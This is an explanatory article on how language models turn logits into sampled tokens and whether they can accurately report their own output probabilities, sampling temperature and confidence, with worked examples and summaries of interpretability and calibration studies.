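# Whether language models can report their own output probabilities and sampling settings

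## How a model's prediction becomes one token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini use such a network to write their answers one small piece at a time. The network computes the probabilities, a separate program called the sampler picks one piece, and the process repeats with that piece added to the text. People often ask these assistants how sure they are, how likely they were to give a particular answer, or whether they run at a high or low "temperature", which is one of the sampler's settings. The assistants usually reply fluently, and researchers have been testing how accurate such replies are. Much of the difficulty arises because the network computes the probabilities but a separate program picks the piece.

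### From text to a distribution

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), and each token has an ID number. Text enters the network as a sequence of these numbers.

Given the unfinished sentence "My favourite season is", the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the network compares a "query" vector at one position with a "key" vector at each position it may draw on, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the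 "values". A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The layer's feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Large models have many layers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers in the vector at every position.

At each token position, the model keeps a running total that starts as the token's original vector. Each layer adds its output to this total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the residual stream. A layer can pass information to a later layer at the same position only through this stream.

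After the last layer, the network compares the vector at the final position ("is") with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a raw score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. For simplicity, suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "summer", "autumn" and "winter", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

The softmax function converts logits, which can be negative and need not add up to 1, into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67 for "summer", 0.24 for "autumn" and 0.09 for "winter". These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. They depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result.

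Work on self-reports often uses two other quantities, surprisal and entropy. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit. A token with probability 0.99 has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits. In the example, "summer" has a surprisal of 0.59 bits, "autumn" 2.03 and "winter" 3.47. Entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution, weighted by each token's probability. Here it is 0.67 × 0.59 + 0.24 × 2.03 + 0.09 × 3.47, or about 1.2 bits. With three tokens, entropy is highest, at 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely, and it falls towards zero as one of them becomes nearly certain.

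The first stage of training, pretraining, reduces surprisal by adjusting the network's parameters to give the highest possible probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgements of its output. The result is a post-trained model, which answers questions as an assistant.

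### The sampler and its settings

A language model computes its scores for possible next tokens, called logits, by ordinary arithmetic, so the same text, parameters and numerical conditions produce the same scores every time. Hydari and Iqbal locate the deliberate randomness of text generation in the next step, the sampler. Commercial services add some accidental variation, because the way they batch requests and round numbers can shift the probabilities slightly. In the formal description given in *Heads or Tails* (2025), the model supplies a conditional distribution, and a separate function takes that distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns one token.

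The three probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, with "summer" covering 0 to 0.67, "autumn" 0.67 to 0.91, and "winter" 0.91 to 1. The random number selects the token whose interval it falls in, so 0.30 selects "summer" and 0.95 selects "winter". Computers generate such numbers with a deterministic algorithm, so repeating a run with the same starting state and all other conditions unchanged produces the same tokens.

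Operators can reshape the distribution before the draw. The commonest tool is the sampling temperature, *T*, a number by which the sampler divides every logit before the softmax:

p(token *i*) = exp(logit *i* / *T*) / sum over all tokens *j* of exp(logit *j* / *T*)

At *T* = 1 the division changes nothing. The example gives these values at three temperatures:

| Temperature | "summer" | "autumn" | "winter" | Entropy (bits) |
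|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding. Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their order. "Summer" is about 2.7 times as likely as "autumn" at *T* = 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. The same random draw can land on different tokens at different temperatures. For example, 0.95 selects "winter" at temperatures 1 and 2 but "autumn" at 0.5. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

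Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, "winter" is removed, "summer" rises to 0.73 and "autumn" to 0.27. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold *p*. With *p* = 0.9 and *T* = 1, the group is again "summer" and "autumn", which together reach 0.91. If the operator first raises the temperature to 2, those two reach only 0.81, so the group also includes "winter".

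Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding two problems with text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they attributed to tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together had too much of the probability. Keeping a fixed number *k* of the most probable tokens doesn't suit every context. A small *k* excludes good words when hundreds would be reasonable, and a large *k* lets in bad ones when only one or two make sense. Top-p sampling instead varies the number of tokens it keeps according to the distribution.

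The decoding settings are temperature, top-k, top-p and any other rule the sampler applies. They can make a token's chance of being sampled differ from the probability the network assigned to it. The network gave "winter" a probability of 0.09, but its chance of being sampled was zero under top-k sampling with *k* = 2, and 0.19 at a temperature of 2 without truncation. "Token probability" here means the probability the network assigns at *T* = 1, before any other setting is applied.

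### What the next step receives

Suppose the sampler draws "winter", which had a probability of 0.09. It appends that token's ID to the text, so the network's next input is "My favourite season is winter". That input doesn't include the 0.09, the probabilities of the other tokens, the random number or the temperature. If the text had begun with a sentence about loving snow and skating, the network might have given "winter" a probability of 0.99, and the sampler would have appended the same ID. The two cases differ only in the earlier words and the vectors the network computed from them. The token would also be the same if a user had typed it.

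Between steps, the software keeps the key and value vectors that attention computed for earlier tokens at each layer. It stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new position. The cache holds only intermediate results, not the finished distribution over the three seasons, but this doesn't settle how much of an earlier prediction later positions can recover.

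Developers may have better information about a model's output probabilities than the model itself does. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek let developers retrieve the logarithms of token probabilities along with the text. These numbers go to the developer's program and do not enter the network's input. Researchers can use them to check a model's self-report. The returned probabilities can be incomplete, and entropies computed from them are probably slightly lower than the true ones.

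### Three different things to report

Questions about a model's "confidence" or "randomness" can refer to any of three quantities, and a model could report one well and the others badly.

A probability self-report is a model's statement of how likely it is, or was, to produce some output. For a single token, the report should be compared with the token's probability or, if the question is about what would actually appear, with its probability after the decoding settings are applied. The probability of a longer output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If "winter" has probability 0.09 and a full stop follows it with probability 0.8, the two tokens together have probability 0.09 × 0.8, or about 0.07. Even good long outputs are very improbable, because there are so many other ways to write them.

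Verbalized confidence is a stated probability that an answer is correct, and it can be higher or lower than the probability of the output. A model asked for the capital of Australia might reply with just the word "Canberra" in 60 per cent of runs and with a full sentence in the rest. The one-word reply then has a probability of 0.6, but a stated confidence of 99 per cent in the answer could be justified. A model that has absorbed a common error might write "Sydney" with probability 0.9, even though that answer is wrong. Every possible reply to the question about a favourite season also has a probability, although the question has no correct answer.

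Decoding settings such as temperature belong to the sampler's configuration, and the network doesn't receive them unless the prompt mentions them. Otherwise, even a model that is excellent at judging its own answers has no direct source for the temperature, only whatever traces the setting leaves in the text.

Accurate reports would have practical uses. A person in a chat window sees only words, and if an assistant writes that it is 90 per cent sure, the person may use that figure to decide whether to check the answer or act on it. Someone who asks an assistant to draw a prize-winner fairly is misled if it describes an uneven distribution as even. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that models able to report on their internal states would give people a strong tool for assessing their behaviour and safety, and that an inability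 to do so would put basic limits on how far people can trust what models say about themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model able to monitor and control its own processing might reliably correct its mistakes and calibrate its confidence.

An accurate report does not show that the model drew on anything internal, since an outsider with the same text might have guessed equally well. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact more reliably than an outside observer who has the same text and uses a comparable amount of computation. Aoki and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the observer cannot reliably recover the fact from the text at all, but the model can because its internal states encode it. Song and colleagues illustrate accurate reporting without privileged access with the example of a sleeper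 whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly announces a fever, but anyone else in the room could have done the same. Researchers disagree about whether a model's equivalent of reading the thermometer should be called "introspection".

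## What later positions can recover of an earlier prediction

The sampler passes only the chosen token's ID to the next step, but the key-value cache still holds intermediate results from earlier positions. Whether a model can report an earlier prediction depends on which of those results a later position can read and how many layers remain to process them.

### Which states a later position can read

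Suppose a model has written "My favourite season is winter" and a user asks how likely it was to write "winter". The network computed that probability at the position of "is". Call the vector at that position state 0 before the first layer, state 1 after it, and so on up to state *L*, where *L* is the number of layers. The network computes its logits from state *L*.

The formulas in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) give the order of access. Attention in layer *l* computes its keys and values from the states that left layer *l* − 1. At a later position, then, layer 1 reads state 0 of "is", layer 2 reads state 1, and layer *L* reads state *L* − 1. There is no layer *L* + 1, so no later position ever reads state *L*, the one that produced the prediction. All the states below it are readable, including the nearly finished one just underneath. In a network with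 80 layers, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it works out like this:

| State at "is" | Layer that reads it at a later position | Full layers left after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 79 |
| 40 | 41 | 39 |
| 79 | 80 | 0 |
| 80 | none | – |

After layer 80 reads state 79, only that layer's feed-forward step and the conversion to logits remain. A longer conversation doesn't help, because whatever a position picks up in layer 41 can reach later positions only from layer 42 upwards. Information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, and it can return to layer 1 only through the text, when the model writes a token that becomes new input.

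Layer 1 at the next token can't use the finished state of "is", even though the software has already computed it by then. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that this restriction comes from training, when the network processes every position of a text at the same time, one layer after another. If layer 1 at one position needed the finished state of an earlier position, it would have to wait for that position to run through every layer, and the parallel training that makes these networks practical would be impossible.

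### Recomputation and memory

A model could in principle recompute an earlier distribution, because the weights and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities at *T* = 1, and both are still there when the user asks. This may be easy for "The capital of Australia is", since the knowledge that made "Canberra" likely is just as available later. It is harder for a favourite season, because the network would have to reproduce the result of its whole depth in a single pass while also processing a different and longer text.

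A later position could also use memory, meaning that its attention reads a stored state that already contains all or part of the prediction. The stored states add no information beyond the weights and the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) formalizes the claim that the key-value cache contains nothing beyond the residual stream, and the residual stream is itself a function of the weights and the tokens. Recomputation and memory therefore differ in the path of the computation, and either could produce the same correct answer.

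As nostalgebraist points out, running a transformer token by token with a cache is the same computation as running it over the whole text at once. So if a user pastes in exactly the token sequence that a model generated, the network builds the same states as it did when generating the text, apart from small rounding differences. The cache doesn't record that a sampler chose "winter". Any sign of that has to come from the text, for example from the markers that show whose turn it is, or from how well the word fits the prediction before it.

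Some software breaks this equivalence by dropping the oldest tokens from the cache to save memory in long conversations. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that the retained states may still contain information from the dropped tokens. A later position could then use information that rerunning the model on the remaining text would not reproduce.

### Where in the network the prediction forms

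Memory is useful only if the readable states contain something close to the final prediction. The usual way to check is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally the network normalises state *L* (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds the learned vector for each token. The logit lens applies the same two operations to an earlier state:

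logits at layer *l* = unembedding matrix × normalised state *l*

Applying the final matrix to a layer's state gives the prediction that the network would make if it stopped at that layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes that such readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because the model was never trained to apply the final matrix to those states. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model relies on may not show up as a top-ranked token. The tuned lens partly addresses this problem by first passing each state through a learned linear translation, trained to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the final one.

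*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models continuing Wikipedia text. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 60 to 80 per cent of early top guesses changed by the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the models chose between them in the second half.

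*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. From around the middle of the network, the logit-lens distribution moved quickly towards the final one, and its five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final five. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where the top prediction often stops changing well before the last layer and later layers mainly adjust the confidence. So the upper-layer states that later positions can read contain a version of the prediction, and are usually a good guide to which token ranked first.

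The exact probabilities settle later than the choice of answer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked the small model Phi-2 on four-option exam questions. Its accuracy stopped improving at about layer 26. The gap between the probability it gave its answers and the share that were right kept growing until layer 28, as the model became overconfident, and then shrank through layer 31, the last layer. A later position that read the state after layer 27 would get the right letter but a misleading probability.

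Part of this adjustment happens in the last layer, where no later position can access it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found what they call entropy neurons in models including GPT-2, Phi-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These neurons write to directions in the residual stream that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Their output makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. This has roughly the same effect as raising the sampler's temperature, and it barely affects which token ranks first. To test the mechanism in GPT-2 Small, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average value, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the normalisation constant made no significant difference.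 For six entropy neurons, most of the effect could depend on the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy far more than the prediction error.

In the season example, suppose that state *L* − 1 at "is" corresponds to logits of 4, 2 and 0 for "summer", "autumn" and "winter", and that the last layer halves them to the 2, 1 and 0 used earlier. A later position that read state *L* − 1 perfectly would get the order right but give "winter" a probability of 0.02 instead of the network's actual 0.09. It could correct this only by also working out what the last layer had done.

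The last layer changes the prediction more in some models than in others. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of words that people had supplied to finish sentences. Those probabilities changed sharply between the last two states in the small version of GPT-2, but gradually from layer to layer in a small Pythia model. Some of the sharp change in GPT-2 may come from the lens, since a state that looks unfinished through the final matrix might still be easy for attention to use. Attention applies its own learned linear maps, so the tuned lens is probably a better guide to what attention could extract.

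### What it costs to use a stored prediction

In ordinary tasks, later positions make little use of these upper states. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time at every position up to a chosen point, then measured how much the computation changed after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the states of "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt. Models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower layers and "Rome" when it was in the top third of the network.

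Single-digit arithmetic was an exception, because replacing earlier states with random vectors was harmless only in about the top tenth of the network. On questions about a passage of text, Mistral-7B never fully recovered from the replacement, whichever layer it was made in. None of these tasks requires a model to know how probable an earlier word was, so the results show that models seldom need late-layer states, not that they can't use them. The results do make it less likely that training has built much machinery for reading those states.

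The limited number of layers is also an obstacle. A report such as "about 10 per cent" takes at least two steps, because the network has to retrieve the earlier prediction and then turn it into words. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied a comparable two-step problem with queries such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The network identified John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono only afterwards. Some queries were answered wrongly even though the model could answer each step correctly on its own. For these, copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one gave the network more layers to finish, and could produce the right answer in up to 66 per cent of cases. That figure counts a case as fixed if any choice of layers worked, so it is an upper limit and not the success rate of a practical repair.

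Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured how early the intermediate result has to arrive. In a 28-layer Qwen model, inserting the right intermediate entity in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent. Inserting it in late layers failed. The network kept reading the entity until about layer 24, but it had to start much earlier. These experiments did not test probabilities, so the comparison is only an analogy. If it holds, it counts against exact self-reports, because a reliable version of the prediction appears only in the upper half of the network, which may be too late to begin a second step. Writing out reasoning first gives the model more passes, but in each of them layer 61 is still the first that can read state 60.

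The sampled token causes a different problem. Once "winter" is in the text, it affects everything computed from that position on, so a network that recomputes its earlier prediction has to exclude that word's influence. A person has a similar difficulty when asked what odds they would have given on a match whose result they now know. Reading the stored states at "is" instead avoids this problem, because a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

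For these reasons, a rough summary is more likely to survive than the exact numbers. At the position of "winter", the network can compare the word that arrived with the prediction stored at "is" and carry forward a signal that the word was unexpected. It might also keep information about whether there was one obvious choice or several. Either would support an answer such as "fairly unlikely" but would not let the model tell 0.09 from 0.05.

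### Why the decoding settings are different

Temperature, top-p and the random seed depend on neither the weights nor the text. If two operators run the same model, one at a temperature of 0.5 and the other at 2, and happen to get the same words, the network's input and every state in every layer are the same in both cases. When asked "What temperature are you running at?", the two copies compute identical probabilities for their answers, however well they can read their stored states. Different predictions at "is", by contrast, always come with different states, because state *L* determines the logits.

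The settings influence which words appear, so the text contains statistical clues to them. With the season probabilities, "winter" is about 12 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5, so its appearance is evidence for the higher value. "Summer" is only 1.7 times as likely at 0.5 as at 2, so it is weak evidence for the lower one. "Winter" also rules out the combination of *T* = 1 and top-p 0.9, which would have removed it. It gives even less information about the random number. At *T* = 1 with no truncation, it implies only that the draw fell between 0.91 and 1.

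All of these inferences depend on knowing the distribution. A model that can't recover how unlikely "winter" was can't tell that its appearance was a clue to the temperature. Estimating the temperature therefore involves every difficulty of recovering probabilities, plus the difficulty of drawing conclusions from a few random events.

An operator can write the sampling settings into the prompt, or give the model a tool that returns the log-probabilities of its output. The model can then report the settings or log-probabilities by copying them. It has no direct way to check whether the temperature given in the prompt is correct, and anyone else who saw the prompt or the tool's output could make the same report.

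### The claim that feed-forward networks cannot introspect

People who doubt that language models can report on their own processing often start from the architecture. A transformer is a feed-forward network, so information passes through its layers once, in one direction. In its strongest form, their argument is that no layer can inspect the layers above it, and that the network discards its final output as soon as the sampler has drawn a token, so only that token is fed back in. They add that the cache only saves time, because the software could delete it and rebuild it from the text. They conclude that whatever a model says about its earlier computation is an inference from the text, which an outsider could also make.

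The term "feed-forward" describes the computation at a single position. Attention connects positions, so each new one can read almost everything that earlier positions wrote to their residual streams. Later positions can't read state *L*, the final probabilities, or any intermediate value that never reached the residual stream.

The fact that the cache can be rebuilt doesn't support the conclusion either. A student's notes on a book may follow entirely from the book and the student's way of thinking, so the student could rewrite them if they were lost. Consulting the notes is still different from rereading the book. Someone else who has only the book can't reproduce them, just as an observer who has the text but not the model's weights can't simply compute the model's states.

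There is also direct evidence that a later position can pick up information that isn't in the text. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the early part of a conversation. They stopped adding the vector before asking the model whether anything had happened, so the change could affect the answer only through the cache. The model's sampled answers were denials, but the logit lens showed a clear signal of detection in the residual stream, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI could work, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

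The model was much worse at identifying which concept the researchers had added. Its answers carried at most 1.36 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had used, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification if each came up equally often. Anthropic reports some introspective awareness in its Claude models too, but calls it "highly unreliable and limited in scope". An added concept is also a large artificial disturbance, whereas the difference between a probability of 0.09 and 0.2 is a small natural one. These results show that reports on earlier computation are possible, but leave open whether models can report probabilities.

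### Telling recomputation from memory

Accuracy can't show whether a model recomputed an earlier prediction from the text or read it from stored states, so an experiment has to make the two disagree. The post *Trajectory-Consistent Authorship* applies this idea to the related question of how a model decides whether a word in its turn was its own. It notes that Anthropic's researchers could plant a false memory by altering cached activations, and argues that this should have failed if the model had recomputed what it would have said.

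The inference is reasonable but needs care, because a later position can access earlier words only through the cache. Recomputation therefore also starts by reading stored states, though mainly those in the lower layers that identify the words. Altering the cache in every layer would disrupt both recomputation and memory.

A cleaner test would change only the upper-layer states, leaving the text and the lower-layer states as they were. The model gives "winter" a probability of 0.09 in the plain version of the season sentence and 0.99 in the version that opens by mentioning a love of snow. In a run of the plain version, the experimenter would replace the upper-layer keys and values at "is" with those from the snow version before the model processes "winter", then ask the model how likely it was to choose that word. If the reported probability rises towards 0.99, the model is reading a stored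 trace, and if it stays near 0.09, the model is recomputing. A figure in between would suggest a mixture.

One control is to transplant states from a different sentence that also gives "winter" a probability of 0.09. If the report still changes, it is responding to the disturbance itself. A second control is to repeat the swap at different depths. If the model is using memory, the effect should begin at about the layers where the lens first shows the season being chosen. The test is informative only if the model's reports are already accurate on unaltered text.

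## Which probability a self-report should be checked against

To check a model's report of its own probabilities, a researcher has to compare it with a measurement, and more than one probability can be measured for a single reply. Suppose someone asks a small model for the capital of France and it replies "Paris". Its probabilities for the first token were 0.60 for "Paris", 0.25 for "The" and 0.15 for "Lyon". Replies that begin with "The" continue as sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris", and 96 per cent of them name Paris. Replies that begin with a city's name give that city as the answer. If the person then asks "How likely were you to say Paris?", the answers 60, 84, 81 and 95 per cent can all be true.

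### The candidates

| Target | Definition | Value for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Probability of the reply's first token at *T* = 1 | 0.60 |
| Whole string | Product of the probabilities of all the reply's tokens | 0.42 for "Paris." |
| Length-normalized string | Geometric mean of those probabilities | 0.65 for "Paris." |
| Meaning | Total probability of all replies that name Paris | 0.84 |
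| After decoding settings | First token, or meaning, as the sampler would produce it at *T* = 0.5 | 0.81, or 0.95 |
| Sample frequency | Share of repeated replies that name Paris | Usually 0.74 to 0.94 in 50 replies at *T* = 1 |
| Frequency after reasoning | The same share when the model reasons in writing first | Depends on the reasoning |
| Correctness | Probability that the answer is right | Not fixed by these numbers |

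The first-token probability is the easiest to get, because it takes only one run. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the whole answer. In the example, it doesn't count replies that name Paris later in a sentence.

The string probability covers the whole reply. If "Paris" has probability 0.6 and the full stop after it has probability 0.7, the reply "Paris." has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris." has seven tokens. If the first has probability 0.25 and each of the other six has 0.9, the sentence has probability 0.25 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.13. It is less likely than "Paris." because the model could have worded the answer in other ways, not because it was less sure about Paris. On long answers this effect can hide how sure the model was. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues,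 2026) tested a confidence score that multiplies a value for every token, on answers whose average length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic questions to 2,403 on graduate-level science. The scores were close to zero for right and wrong answers alike.

Length normalization removes the penalty for length by taking the *n*th root of the product for a reply of *n* tokens:

normalized score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

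This gives 0.65 for "Paris." and 0.75 for the seven-token sentence, although the sentence is about a third as likely. The normalized score describes a typical token in the reply. It isn't the probability of any event, so it can't measure how often the model would say something. It can still be useful for ranking answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the probability of a meaning exactly. A function sorts every possible reply to a prompt into classes, such as "Paris" and "Lyon", and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it. In the example, that is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.84. There are too many strings to add up directly, so they estimate the sum by drawing 50 replies at *T* = 1, reducing each to a short answer, and counting. For open-ended questions, they use another language model to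 extract and group the answers. If the true probability is 0.84, the standard error of the estimate is about five percentage points with 50 replies and about twelve with ten.

Decoding settings change all of these figures. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 become 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. If one token determines the city in the longer sentences, the 0.96 probability that they name Paris also rises to nearly 1, and the total for replies that name Paris is 0.95. With top-p set to 0.8 and *T* = 1, the sampler would drop both "Lyon" and the 4 per cent of sentences that name another city, so every reply would name Paris.

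Changing the temperature can change which meaning is most likely, even though it never changes how tokens rank by probability. Suppose that at *T* = 1 two wordings for Paris have probability 0.3 each and "Lyon" has 0.4. The probability of Paris is then 60 per cent, but it falls to 39 per cent at *T* = 0.25, and greedy decoding always produces "Lyon". A researcher therefore can't calculate a meaning's probability at one temperature from its probability at another, and has to sample at the temperature of interest.

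### When the model reasons first

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain usually states the conclusion by the end, so the tokens of the final answer are highly predictable. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's chains on a question lead to one city and 30 per cent to another, and the final answer follows its chain with probability 0.99. The answer token will then have a probability of 0.99 in every run, including the runs that end in the less common answer. The split of about 70 to 30 shows up only across repeated complete runs.

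Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this problem in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning converged on 3, the model's probability for that answer rose sharply and ended higher than it was without reasoning. Across their tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable for this purpose and often became more so.

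It therefore matters a lot where in the reasoning a researcher reads the probability. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned through mathematics problems. Most readings were close to the probability either without any reasoning or after all of it. The answer often settled after 13–23 per cent of the reasoning in a Gemma model from Google, and after 43–68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. The correct response to "How likely were you to give that answer?" changes at the point where the answer settles.

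### Right numbers and right rankings

A researcher can measure a model's probability of naming Paris on a single question, but can check its stated confidence that an answer is correct only over many answers, because each answer is either right or wrong. The stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers stated with 80 per cent confidence are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from passing. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

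ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60 per cent confidence, of which 20 are right. Accuracy is 0.1 below confidence in the first group and 0.2 below in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

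AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.71. If it stated 80 and 40 per cent instead of 90 and 60, its ECE would fall to zero and its AUROC would stay the same.

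A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Since 60 of the 100 answers are right, a model that stated 60 per cent every time would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Müller and colleagues warn about this case after finding that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one multiple-choice option for almost every question. They distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence. A mathematical correction can fix scores that are uniformly too high, but it can't restore differences that the scores no longer contain.

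ECE and AUROC in this form need a right or wrong label for each answer, so they suit verbalized confidence. The equivalent checks for a probability self-report are the average distance between the stated and measured probabilities and the rank correlation between them. A model that reported 30 per cent for an output measured at 60 per cent, and 42 per cent for one measured at 84 per cent, would rank the two correctly even though each reported figure was half the measured one.

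### One answer scored in three contexts

After choosing a target, a researcher must still decide which text should come before the answer when measuring its probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied how much this choice affects the common comparison between a model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer's tokens. Earlier studies disagree about which of the two better predicts correctness.

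Kim and Kang used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and four sets of questions covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and school or university subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 answers. In the original prompt, they asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then held the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, fed the answer's tokens back into the model after different opening texts, and took the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities as the token score.

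In the bare context, the user's message contained the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply began with the answer. The second context moved "Answer:" to the start of the model's reply. The third used the original prompt and began the reply with "Guess:", after which the model had generated the answer.

They measured the gap between the ECE of the stated confidence and that of the token score. In the bare context, the average size of the gap was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt shifted the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. The 95 per cent interval of the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations. The better-scoring method changed in eight combinations, and the intervals supported all eight changes.

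The average ECE of the token score was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and under the original prompt (0.308), but the errors were in opposite directions. In the bare context, the token score averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. Under the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Which context gave better calibration therefore depended on how often the model was right. For a model with 70 per cent accuracy, a score of 0.15 is far too low and 0.73 is about right, but for a model with 30 per cent accuracy, 0.15 is closer. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of those with accuracy below one half.

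The rankings changed too, so a simple rescaling can't explain the result. The token score's AUROC improved in every combination, and its average rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the average for stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The average shift in the AUROC gap was 0.189, compared with a bare-context gap of 0.145. The measure with the higher AUROC again changed in eight combinations where the intervals supported the change, and in five more based on point estimates alone.

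Kim and Kang changed the prompt one piece at a time to find the cause. Moving "Answer:" made little difference. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess accounted for most of the change. Stated confidence had the higher average AUROC before that instruction was added, and the token score had a slightly higher one afterwards. Asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking when the reply began with "Guess:". The sizes of these effects depend on the order of the edits, so they don't show exactly how much each part of the prompt contributed.

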